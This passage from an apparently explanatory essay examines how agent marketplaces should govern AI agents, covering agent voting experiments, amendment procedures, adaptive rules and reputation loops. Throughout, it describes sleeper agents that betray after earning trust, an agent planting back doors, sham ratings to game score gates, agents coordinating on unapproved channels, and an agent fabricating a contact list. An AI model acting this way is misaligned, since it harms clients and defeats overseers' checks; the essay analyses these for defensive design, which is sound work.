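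### Local knowledge and willing compliance

Agent A's knowledge is most useful when it concerns something the exchange's logs do not record, such as why a repair needed an unusual permission. A may also discover that compulsory reviews delay urgent security fixes, but the owner may find that delay in the logs.

Extra voters also add little if they share a model and therefore its mistakes. If r is the correlation between any two agents' votes, the average of n votes is about as reliable as the average of

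n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. With r = 0.3, 101 agents are worth about 3.3 independent voters, and a million would be worth hardly more.

Discussion may not correct shared errors either. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between agents can amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its original preferences. The effect depends on group size, so testing one agent or a small group may not predict how a large electorate will vote.

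Agents also gain local knowledge only if they live under the rules. In the *NomicLaw* simulation (2025), agents propose, justify and vote on rules for AI. An agent earns 10 points when its proposal wins, but no rule ever takes effect, so the votes cannot reflect experience of how a rule works.

The argument about compliance is weaker still. People may remember a vote and feel bound by the result, but an agent may have no record of a vote it cast the day before. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents adopt a norm by vote, and the software then broadcasts it to guide their later decisions. The software could broadcast a norm from the owner in the same way. An experiment could test whether voting itself matters by giving two groups the same rules and telling only one group that its members had chosen the rules. The studies discussed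 here did not do this.

Operators, however, do remember, so one that helped set the score requirement may be less inclined to evade it, as Ostrom's argument implies. But C's operator may vote for a rule because it helps C get write access, and tell C to argue that the rule benefits everyone.

### A fishery that agents govern in Python

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested self-rule with GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and permanently leaves the game if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so the agents can take half the fish from a full lake every round without depleting it.

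All three scenarios start with a capacity of 100, but in two of them it soon falls:

| Scenario | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the surplus from the early rounds is just enough to cover the later shortage. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed only four agents in the long run.

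After the harvest, the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose one law, written as a Python function. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the shared treasury or the group's membership. The software runs each proposal in an isolated copy of the game and returns any errors to its author, who has two attempts to fix them. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

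Rehm tested eight models from four providers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs of each model per condition. One model played all five agents in a run, so all the voters were copies of the same model. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving. Agents exiled by law do not count as starved.

| Scenario | Without laws | With laws |
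|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance, nine runs in 40, is encouraging for self-rule but not conclusive. It would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but it is not after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.21). It also varied by model. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while groups of Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

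When Rehm then let the agents use extended reasoning under fatal scarcity, success rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every successful group had reduced its membership. A treasury of 100 units also raised success to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The treasury could cover the long-run shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, so the agents only had to pass a law to distribute it.

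Giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote raised success to only 15%, and all six successes came from two models. Agents with this power enacted 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 in the groups with extended reasoning, so the experiment does not separate the effect of one-agent rule from the effect of passing fewer laws.

### Why the exile laws failed

The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals in the basic version of the game. Only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits. Rehm concludes that the vote, rather than a lack of ideas, prevented the groups from saving themselves.

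Voters had good reason to reject some of the laws, though. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to exile would have removed at least two, even though a full lake could feed four. Exiling more than one could make sense if the agents had already overfished the lake, but a voter could reasonably object to losing more members than necessary. Only one of the 91 passed. It exiled four agents, including its author, and that group was the only one in the basic version to survive fatal scarcity without starvation.

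To find out what the voters were responding to, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and showed agents altered versions of it. In one version, the exile took effect immediately and the preview named the victim. In another, it took effect only in a later crisis, so the preview showed no one leaving. Further versions named the future victim or gave only the number of agents to be exiled immediately. The table shows the share of agents that voted yes:

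| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Exile now | 8% | 15% |
| Exile later | 33% | 55% |

(The 15% comes from a follow-up test, in which the immediate version with a name received 9%.)

Delaying the exile had a larger effect than leaving out the name. These percentages are shares of individual votes, not of laws passed. If five agents voted independently at these rates, a majority would approve the immediate, named exile 0.5% of the time and the later, unnamed one 59% of the time. If all five were copies that always voted alike, the approval rates would remain 8% and 55%.

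The voters generally understood the delayed law, since 67% mentioned the exile when they explained their vote. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, 80% mentioned the exile and support fell to 35%. That was still about eight times the support for the immediate version shown as code.

Preferring the delayed version can be reasonable, because the crisis may never come. Not knowing the victim also made the agents more impartial, in that they approved their own possible exile as readily as another agent's. Once the ballot named the future victim, support fell by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent. This is a good argument for adopting general rules before anyone knows whom they will affect.

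### Votes as evidence of judgement

The agents' reactions to a single sentence added to the prompt are harder to defend. Under fatal scarcity, 34% voted for their own immediate exile when nothing was added. A sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about pursuing their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. The law and the state of the lake were the same in all three cases.

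Information about the consequences had less influence. Telling voters that another agent would not survive its exile reduced support by 10 points, and telling them that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. The larger drop comes closest to showing judgement, because the law met none of those conditions. Agents expressed ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so their stated concern did not predict how they would vote.

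A majority vote by agents is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good, because the result may reflect the wording of the ballot or the agents' instructions. On the exchange, an operator can change its agents' instructions at any time. The owner should repeat an important vote with different neutral wordings and refer the decision to people if the result changes. Repeating the vote can show whether the wording affected the result, but it would not reveal a private instruction from C's operator to support whatever helps C.

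### One vote per agent, or per operator

Giving each agent one vote on rule changes leaves the vote vulnerable to the same false identities that corrupt ratings. If 100 agents vote 60 to 40 against lowering the requirement for write access, C's operator can reverse the result by opening 21 more accounts. The system would be unfair even without false accounts, because a company that runs 200 honest copies of A would have 200 votes, while the developer of B would have one.

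Votes could instead depend on money or completed work. If they depended on money, wealthy operators could buy the rules they want. Completed work is harder to buy, but established operators could use their votes to raise the score requirement and keep B out. Each operator could also get votes equal to the square root of its number of agents, so an operator with 100 agents would get ten. But an operator that can pass as 100 separate operators would still get 100 votes.

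One vote per certified operator fits the exchange best, because operators control their agents' instructions and can be held to account for their votes. Certification remains expensive, and a company could still gain extra votes by registering subsidiaries, but that costs more than opening extra accounts. Agents could draft proposals and point out problems but not vote.

Changes to safety rules should need a majority of clients as well as a majority of operators. Clients don't have to follow the rules for repairs, but they are harmed when a back door reaches the shared repository. If operators alone decide, they may abolish a costly review that mainly benefits clients.

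### Agents' amendments against an evolved constitution

*Internal vs. External* compared rules that agents make for themselves with rules found by an outside search. It used three games, each with six agents built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025. One group started without a constitution, and every ten turns its members could propose amendments and adopt them by majority vote. The paper calls this deliberation, although the agents voted without debating. A second group received a fixed constitution from an evolutionary search, in which a program generated, tested and improved candidate rules before the game. A third group had no constitution throughout.

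The results use a stability score,

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C,

where P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive and C is conflict or free-riding. An overseer removed the agent that contributed least, or had the least wealth, every ten turns. At most a third of the agents could therefore survive, which limited the score to 0.60.

In a grid world where teams gathered materials for construction projects, the evolved constitution scored 0.458 and the one the agents amended themselves scored about 0.319. In a trading game, neither constitution made a significant difference. *Internal vs. External* attributes this to private information, since a good offer depends on what the partner wants, so a general rule cannot specify it.

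The third game, a public goods game, helps explain when each method works. Each player receives 10 tokens per round and can put any number into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. With six players and m = 1.5, each contributed token returns 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.25 to the contributor, so each player earns more by keeping tokens and letting the others contribute. A player can also spend a token to take 3 tokens from another player as punishment.

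The search had optimised the constitution for m = 1.5, and the experiment then used it unchanged with lower multipliers:

| Multiplier m | No constitution | Agents' amendments | Evolved constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 1.5, the evolved constitution did better because its instructions were exact. Agents had to contribute all 10 tokens and spend one to punish anyone who did not. The agents' own rules were vaguer or harder to enforce. One set a minimum contribution of 7 tokens and another set a 5% penalty for low contributions, but both relied on voluntary compliance. In 30 runs across the three games, the agents never adopted the costly punishment that the search had found.

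*Internal vs. External* suggests that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Agents in Rehm's fishery proposed exile, so this reluctance is not universal, at least when agents draft laws. Players in the public goods game also had a selfish reason not to punish others, because punishing cost them a token and the overseer removed the poorest player.

The comparison also favored the search, which went through 30 iterations before the game began, whereas the agents had to learn during a single 40-turn game and played the first ten turns without rules. Giving the agents several practice games would show how much of the gap comes from self-rule itself.

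At m = 0.75, the evolved constitution became harmful, because every 10 tokens in the pool turned into 7.5. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapt to it. This supports Ostrom's point about local knowledge, although an outside controller that saw the new multiplier could also have run the search again. The scores are harder to interpret, because the main text describes productivity in this game as use of the shared pool, which should fall when agents contribute less. It does not explain why the other groups' scores rose.

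The paper proposes combining the methods by starting with an evolved constitution and letting agents amend it, but does not test the combination. On the exchange, this would give operators tested rules to start with, but they could vote out the enforcement that made those rules work.

### A game about changing the rules

The philosopher Peter Suber invented the game Nomic to explore self-amendment. As *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains, changing the rules is itself a move in the game. This leads to a paradox when players use a rule to authorize its own amendment. It also makes the game hard to automate, because a program that checks whether moves are valid would need continual changes. Rehm's fishery avoids the problem by fixing what a law can alter, so that only the laws themselves can change.

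Suber's original rules require unanimity for the first two rounds of turns and then a simple majority, unless the players decide otherwise. If each of five voters independently supports a proposal with a probability of 80%, a majority approves it 94% of the time, but all five approve it only 33% of the time. With 20 voters, all approve it about 1% of the time. Copies that always vote alike would approve it unanimously 80% of the time in a group of any size, so a unanimity rule may seem workable in tests with copies and then block almost every proposal in a mixed group.

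In *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies* (2026), Romero used Nomic to compare models of different sizes from two families. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, an AI-generated summary of the study, medium-sized models adopted rules most effectively and proposed the most varied amendments. Small models rarely changed the rules. Large models tended to vote restrictively or reach gridlock, especially in groups that mixed model sizes.

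An exchange should therefore not expect a model upgrade to improve its self-government. A high rate of rule adoption also doesn't prove that medium-sized models govern well, because the new rules may be making the group's situation worse, while a group that looks inactive can be rejecting bad proposals. The comparison would require measuring how well the groups fared under the rules they adopted.

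### Designing an amendment procedure

The procedure must first set who may propose a change. If every account can submit proposals, C's operator can flood the exchange with them until voters stop reading. The exchange could limit each operator to one proposal a month and require support from two unrelated operators before a vote. Clients should also be able to propose changes, since they are often the first to discover a faulty repair.

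A quorum, or minimum turnout, prevents a handful of voters from changing the rules, but it can give opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose that, of 100 operators, 30 support a proposal, 25 oppose it and 45 do not vote. With a quorum of 50, the proposal passes, but the opponents could defeat it by abstaining, because only 30 operators would take part. Requiring more votes for than against, and at least 25 in favour, instead of a quorum removes this incentive.

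Rehm's sandbox caught programming errors and forbidden changes, but it previewed a rule's effects only on the current state. On the exchange, a rule that suspends the ten lowest-rated agents whenever complaints exceed 50 a month would appear harmless in a quiet month. A sandbox trial should therefore run each proposal on past records and simulated crises. Voters should see how many newcomers, established agents and clients the rule would affect, but not their names. This would keep some of the impartiality Rehm observed while still showing voters the rule's consequences.

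Waiting two weeks before a rule takes effect gives operators time to find loopholes or leave, but the delay can do harm in an emergency. In Rehm's fishery, all seven groups that first exiled a member in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of six that waited until round 6 or later. The early groups may have been healthier to begin with, but the pattern is a reason to exempt emergency suspensions of write access from the delay.

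An expiry date prevents a rule from staying in force merely because nobody proposes to repeal it. The rule might lapse after six months, for example, unless the voters renew it. This would help with rules that depend on changing conditions, such as a rule on contributions to a pool whose returns may fall. Safety rules should not expire this way, because voters could then abolish the review of repository changes by doing nothing.

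**Protected rules.** Rehm's agents could not create resources, remove every member or change the sandbox that enforced these limits. An exchange should similarly protect its logs, the gate that controls write access, and the definition of who may vote. It must also protect the amendment procedure. Suppose abolishing reviews takes a two-thirds majority, but changing that requirement takes only a simple majority. Operators with 60% of the votes could first lower the requirement and then abolish the reviews. Lowering a voting threshold should therefore require at least the majority that the threshold sets.

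Some rules can be made harder to change than others. The long-running game Agora Nomic assigns every rule a "power" between 0.1 and 4.0, and an exchange could use a similar scale. A simple majority of operators might be enough to change the format of a bid, while changing the score requirement for write access would also need a majority of clients. A change to the gate itself would need an independent security review and then the owner's approval, because a mistake there could make it impossible to enforce any other rule.

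## When adaptive rules do better than fixed ones

A sound amendment procedure lets an exchange change its rules, but the exchange also needs a reason to change them. The argument for adaptive rules has four premises:

1. Agents' behaviour changes in ways that designers cannot foresee.
2. The change shows in the data that the exchange collects.
3. The exchange can adjust the rule before most of the harm occurs.
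4. The adjustment does not itself make behaviour worse.

The premises can hold for one rule and fail for another. For example, it may make sense to adapt the share of trial jobs for newcomers but keep the conditions for write access fixed.

### Unforeseen behaviour

A designer can prevent the effects of an attack without foreseeing the attack. For example, requiring an independent review of every change to the shared repository may stop a kind of back door that nobody had thought of. A rule that allows only listed actions also covers new misconduct from the first day, whereas an adaptive rule has to learn from it.

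Such lists also block useful new behaviour, and someone has to update them. Numerical settings go out of date in a way that bans do not. If operators upgrade their models and the typical score rises from 0.85 to 0.95, a minimum score of 0.80 no longer separates careful agents from careless ones. Unforeseen change is therefore a better reason to adapt thresholds, prices and shares of work than to adapt prohibitions.

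### What the data can show

An exchange can adapt only to what it records. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agents coordinated on an unapproved channel that the rules for known channels did not cover. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) report a smaller case from their own system, where some 10,000 research agents share a pool of computing time. One agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. The system kept the labs' identities separate, but its rules did not cover the list of jobs.

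An exchange can produce some of the missing data by planting faults. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest adding known bad outputs to the work that human reviewers approve. If the exchange plants 50 faulty changes and reviewers catch 45, their detection rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The owner can then estimate how often faults of that kind get through, but not how many sleepers there are or whether C's back door resembles the planted faults.

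### Whether the exchange can react in time

As with permissions, whether an adaptive rule does better than a fixed one depends on how much harm an agent can do before the rule tightens, and also on what it would take to prevent that harm.

Suppose a fixed rule requires every repair to be reviewed, while an adaptive rule starts reviewing an agent's work only after the agent's score falls below 0.5. Suppose also that one spoiled repair is as great a loss as ten reviews. With γ = 0.95 and ω = 1, a sleeper can spoil 12 repairs before its score falls that far. On private copies, that is as great a loss as 120 reviews, so the adaptive rule does better if fewer than one repair in 120 is the start of a betrayal.

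In a repository that serves 500 clients, the same 12 bad changes spoil 6,000 repairs, which wastes as much work as 60,000 reviews would take. The adaptive rule then saves work only if betrayals are rarer than one in 60,000 changes. These figures hold if reviews catch every bad change and clients notice failures at once. The case for the fixed rule is weaker if reviews miss some bad changes, and stronger if clients are slow to notice failures.

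### The merits of fixed rules

Operators can plan around a fixed rule. B's developer can work out how many good jobs B needs to reach a requirement of 0.80, but not if the requirement rises whenever other agents improve. A fixed rule also gives fair notice, which A did not get when the owner raised the requirement to 0.90 overnight. An adaptive rule can offer some of the same security if the exchange limits how far and how fast the requirement can rise. Suppose it can rise from 0.80 to at most 0.90, by no more than 0.02 a month. A, at 0.86, would keep its access until at least the fourth increase, so its operator would have time to improve its record.

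Designers can also analyse a fixed procedure before anyone uses it. Chugh and colleagues had a professor's agent arrange a group meeting with the agents of three teaching assistants. When all the agents were honest and wrote to the whole group, they succeeded in 90% of runs. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, they booked the meeting in none of the runs where every agent used GPT-5.4, and in 30% when the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had no instructions on how many people were enough for the meeting or who could postpone it. Chugh and colleagues propose formal protocols, called contracts, that settle such points and that designers can check in advance for deadlocks and unsafe outcomes.

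A designer can do the same for an adaptive rule by checking every version it may take. But switching between two safe versions can be unsafe. Suppose one version requires a review before each write, and the other requires a review within a day after it. If C writes under the later-review version and the exchange switches before the day is over, nobody reviews the change. The exchange can prevent this by finishing each job under the review rule that applied when the job began. Suspensions should be an exception because, as Reid and colleagues point out, withdrawing a permission during a task must interrupt the agent.

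Responsibility is also easier to assign for a fixed rule. If an agent with a score of 0.81 causes damage when the requirement is 0.80, whoever chose 0.80 can answer for that choice. If a program lowered the requirement because D's false ratings made the market look safe, D's operator, the program's developer and the owner can all blame one another. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability to particular roles in advance. For each adaptive rule, the exchange should name a responsible person and keep every version of the rule and the data that led to it.

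Fixed rules have a weakness of their own, which is that C's operator needs to learn how to exploit them only once.

### How agents respond to a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this exploitation as a game. A "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. An applicant, called the "Contestant", can then change its features, at a cost, to get accepted. The Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the Contestant's original features. For instance, the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

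On the exchange, C's operator can buy a better score with sham jobs, which cost it only 5 each when D hires C. If γ = 0.95 and ω = 1, and C has a settled score of s, then n perfect sham ratings raise the score to

1 − (1 − s) · 0.95ⁿ.

Eight sham jobs cost 40 and raise C from 0.70 to 0.80. If write access is worth slightly more than 100 to the operator, the operator still gains from running 20 sham jobs, which are enough to bring any agent that starts at 0.44 or above to 0.80.

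The owner could respond by raising the requirement to 0.93. Then 20 sham jobs would help only agents with an honest score of about 0.80 or more, the group the owner wanted to admit. This would keep C out, but A, an honest agent at 0.86, would now have to buy 14 sham jobs or lose its access.

Making manipulation more expensive works better. If each sham job cost 50 instead of 5, the operator could afford only two, and a requirement of 0.80 would keep out everyone below about 0.78. Evidence that C cannot fake without giving up its attack works better still. Hardt and colleagues give the example of spam, where removing a link to malicious software also defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, C can pass a thorough independent review only by leaving out the back door.

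Hiding the requirement is less reliable. Hardt and colleagues note that information about a rule can leak and that outsiders can often infer the rule from the decisions it produces. C's operator could estimate the requirement by watching when its accounts gain access.

In an experiment on review spam from a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to anticipate manipulation did better than a standard one, even when there was little manipulation and its costs were estimated wrongly. An owner who knows what manipulation costs agents can choose such a rule in advance and keep it fixed. Repeated adjustment is useful when the owner does not know how agents will respond.

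### When repeated retuning settles

If agents respond to a rule, each adjustment to it changes the data used for the next adjustment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people change their features to get a better decision.

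Perdomo and colleagues show that retuning a rule on the latest data settles at a single stable setting if

ε < γ/β.

ε measures how far the data shift when the rule changes by one unit. γ, which is not the forgetting factor here, measures how sharply the loss (the quantity the owner wants to minimise) curves upward around its minimum. β measures how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the rule or the data. In words, agents must respond weakly enough that each correction is smaller than the one before.

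Suppose the owner forecasts θ, the share of repairs that agents will spoil next month, and audits more repairs when the forecast is high. Each month the owner replaces the forecast with the share just observed, which minimizes squared error on that month's data. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retuning settles if ε is less than 1, meaning that raising the forecast by one percentage point changes the share of spoiled repairs by less than one point.

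Consider two populations of agents. In one, the share of spoiled repairs is 0.30 − 0.5θ, so ε = 0.5. In the other, it is 0.50 − 1.5θ, or zero if that is negative, so ε = 1.5. The table shows the forecasts in per cent, starting from 10% in both cases:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response, latest month's data | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Strong response, latest month's data | 10 | 35 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
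| Strong response, average of all months' data | 10 | 35 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 19.8 | 19.9 |

A forecast of 20% would be stable in both populations. With the weak response, the owner's forecast reaches 20% within a few months. With the strong response, it eventually alternates between 0% and 50%. When the owner expects no spoiled repairs and cuts the audits, agents spoil half the repairs. The owner then audits heavily, finds no spoiled repairs and cuts the audits again.

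All-or-nothing rules are especially prone to this. Suppose C attacks only when the exchange does not review writes. After a month with reviews and no attacks, the owner drops the reviews as unnecessary, then restores them after a month of attacks. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version of this case in which the rule alternates forever and no stable setting exists. Any score requirement can cause a similar jump, because an agent just below it has a strong reason to act and an agent far below it has none.

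The remedy in the last row of the table is to tune the rule on all past months instead of only the latest one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for any learning method with vanishing regret, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single setting in hindsight. If the owner picks at random among all the settings that such a method has used, the mixture is approximately stable, however abruptly agents respond. In the review example, the exchange could review a random half of all writes.

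A rule with a long memory is slow to adjust when the agents undergo a real change. A short memory catches sleepers sooner but can cause swings when agents respond to the rule. An exchange can use both by discounting old behavior quickly in its scores while tuning its requirements on a long history.

A stable rule can be a bad one. In both populations, the owner's forecast ends up at an accurate 20%, so agents still spoil a fifth of all repairs. With the strong response, fixing the audit level as if the forecast were one third would have stopped the spoiling altogether, though the forecast would have been wrong every month. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable setting can be the worst one available when the loss accounts for the agents' response. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee has the same limit, since it compares the mixture with other settings on the data that the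 mixture produced, not on the data that those settings would have produced. The owner should therefore judge a rule by the harm that occurs under it, not by how accurate or steady it is.

### How one wrong rating spreads

Adaptive rules for reputation, task allocation and access can also reinforce one another. An agent with a higher score gets more tasks, which produce more evidence and a case for wider permissions. Wider permissions let it finish more jobs on time, which raises its score again. In the same way, a lower score can lead to fewer tasks and narrower permissions, which lower the score further.

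Suppose A has a score of 0.90, write access requires 0.88, and D falsely reports one of A's repairs as a failure. With γ = 0.95, A's score drops to 0.855 and it loses write access. Its repairs now have to wait for a reviewer, so some arrive late and clients rate them as failures. The lower score also brings A fewer jobs, and so fewer chances to outweigh the false rating. If the exchange weights raters by their standing, A's praise for B counts for less too, and B's score falls even though nobody has complained about B.

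A simple approximation shows how much the loop can add. Let Δ be the direct effect of the false rating on A's score, and let g be the further loss that each point of lost score causes after one trip round the loop. Ignoring forgetting, the total loss is

Δ + gΔ + g²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − g), if g is less than 1.

With Δ = 0.045 and g = 0.8, A loses 0.225 in total and ends up at about 0.68. If g is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until A has no work left. g is the product of the links from score to tasks, from tasks to permissions and from permissions back to score. Halving any one link therefore lowers g from 0.8 to 0.4, in which case A loses only 0.075 in total and ends up at about 0.83.

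A false record can also gain credibility just by being stored. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. On the exchange, a rating should link to the job and the evidence behind it, so that an agent cannot mistake a copy of a claim for independent evidence.

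### Where to break the loop

An independent check can remove the false rating before it does more damage. In Asaria and colleagues' system, agents that lead research projects apply for computing time. Some of these agents, called "skeptics", apply to replicate or refute other projects, and they never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. In one case, a lab that had no part in an earlier study rebuilt the whole training process and found an advantage more than twice as large as the original estimate. Other labs that tested the claim disagreed, so the check exposed a dispute that would have stayed hidden if people had trusted a single result. On the exchange, a tester who does not know A's score or D's complaint could repeat the disputed repair.

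Even a checker built on a different model may share the first model's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Random assignment weakens the link between scores and work. Asaria and colleagues expect early success to compound once reputation affects funding, so their design adds a lottery among proposals close to the funding line when reviewers can see an applicant's reputation. They don't specify the width of that band, but on the exchange it could be based on the noise in the scores. With γ = 0.95, the settled score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the difference between two such agents' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Agents with scores within 0.07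 of each other could draw lots for the job. A, at 0.855, would then have the same chance as an equally good rival at 0.90.

Keeping separate scores for skill and misconduct weakens the link between tasks and permissions. If write access depends only on misconduct and reviewed changes, A loses some work after a late delivery but keeps its write access. D's complaint could still hurt A if it alleged sabotage, so sabotage complaints need the strictest checks.

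Weightier rules should also change more slowly. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, distinguish between updating a model and deploying it, because agents respond only to the deployed version. They compare deployment after every update with deployment after several, and either can work better, depending on how strongly behaviour responds. The owner can therefore re-estimate the best score requirement every day but change the actual requirement twice a year. A possible schedule is:

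| What changes | How often |
|---|---|
| Scores | After every job |
| Share of trial jobs for newcomers | Every month |
| Score requirement for write access | At most twice a year, after a vote |
| The gate that enforces it | Only after a security review |

Some limits should stay fixed, where the adaptive rules cannot change them. In Asaria and colleagues' system, a human "mayor" sets the total amount of computing time. Agents might one day rewrite the calls for proposals and the instructions for reviewers, since these are only text, but they cannot increase that total. A daily cap on repository changes could set a similar limit on the exchange, as long as no score or vote by agents can raise it.

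### A fair test of adaptive rules

Researchers should compare an adaptive rule with the best fixed rule they can find, since they would learn little about adaptation by comparing it with no rule at all. They should choose the fixed rule in practice runs, freeze it, and then test both rules in new runs. The software must enforce the fixed rule, because one that exists only in the prompt would be too easy to beat. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions against collusion brought no reliable improvement.

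Researchers can also record the settings that the adaptive rule chose in one run and replay them in a different run for comparison. If the replayed settings work just as well, the benefit came from varying the rule, not from responding to the agents.

Tests of adaptive rules should include runs in which the agents' behaviour changes midway. In a run of 1,000 jobs, for example, a fifth of the agents could start to sabotage repairs after job 500. In other runs, operators could upgrade their models at that point, making the agents more reliable, or nothing could change. A good adaptive rule would tighten after the sabotage and relax after the upgrade. If the rule also changes a lot when behaviour stays the same, it is reacting to noise.

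Tests of an adaptive rule should include at least some attackers that know the rule and the formula that adjusts it. The attackers' operators should get several practice runs so they can change their agents' instructions. An attacker that knows only the current threshold can stay just above it, but one that knows the formula might also use false ratings to move the threshold. Fixed rules need the same test, since attackers have more time to find a weakness in them.

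Researchers should include harm to honest agents in their main results, along with the number of attackers caught. They could report how many honest agents the exchange suspended, how much income those agents lost and how long good newcomers waited for their first job. They should also report recovery time, such as the number of jobs until the rate of spoiled repairs returns to its earlier level, and the total damage up to that point. Total damage matters because a rule that recovers in 50 jobs after one disastrous change may be worse than one that takes 200 jobs to deal with minor faults.

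Each rule also needs enough runs. The success rates in the DART experiment had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points between runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of roughly 4 points takes five independent runs per rule, and detecting 3 points takes about ten. Using the same random seeds for both rules could reduce the number of runs needed.

None of the experiments on agent societies described so far meets all these conditions. Chen and colleagues compared their controller with fixed policies but did not change the agents' behaviour midway. The attackers in DART did change their behaviour, but they did not try to exploit the removal threshold. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner or with unorganised agents using the same amount of computing. They cite a study of 16 agents in which review panels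 and reputation led to better findings than independent work on the same budget. That study supports having institutions, but it is not evidence for changing them as behaviour changes.

### What the Australian report asks of deployers

Reid and colleagues' non-binding report of August 2026 offers organisations a framework for deciding whether to deploy agents and which controls to use, but makes no policy recommendations. Both decisions depend on who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may accept common rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority.

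The repair exchange belongs to the middle group, with the owner as mediator. A's operator can restrict A's tools and log its actions, but it cannot inspect C or change the exchange's rules. Reid and colleagues would therefore have the operator rely on the participation agreement and the shared infrastructure for other protections, including common definitions, joint tests and a way to settle disputes. The operator should also recognise when those protections are too weak for it to take part.

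Several of the controls in the report bear directly on the choice between fixed and adaptive rules:

| Control | What can adapt | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Check authority at every sensitive action | The agent's current permissions | The check itself |
| Limit the workload of human reviewers | The speed of agents or the number of reviewers | The most that one reviewer may handle |
| Send only risky actions to a person | The risk rating of an action | Human review of irreversible actions |
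| Keep agents on monitored channels | The list of approved channels | The ban on all others |
| Test in increasingly realistic settings | The number of agents and their freedom to act | The need to pass before the next step |

In each row, something adapts within a fixed limit. The limit on reviewers, for example, keeps them from rushing when demand rises. Suppose three reviewers can each check 40 changes a day carefully, and agents' output rises from 100 changes a day to 200. An exchange that adapted only to demand would have the reviewers work faster and miss more. Under Reid and colleagues' rule, it would have to slow the agents down or hire two more reviewers.

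Reid and colleagues are more cautious about letting agents earn a wider role. They raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, whose employer gathers evidence over time instead of relying on one assessment at the start. But they list this as an open question, because an agent is not answerable for its actions the way an apprentice is. On the exchange, the operator would have to bear the consequences, for example by losing a deposit if its agent abuses the access it has earned.
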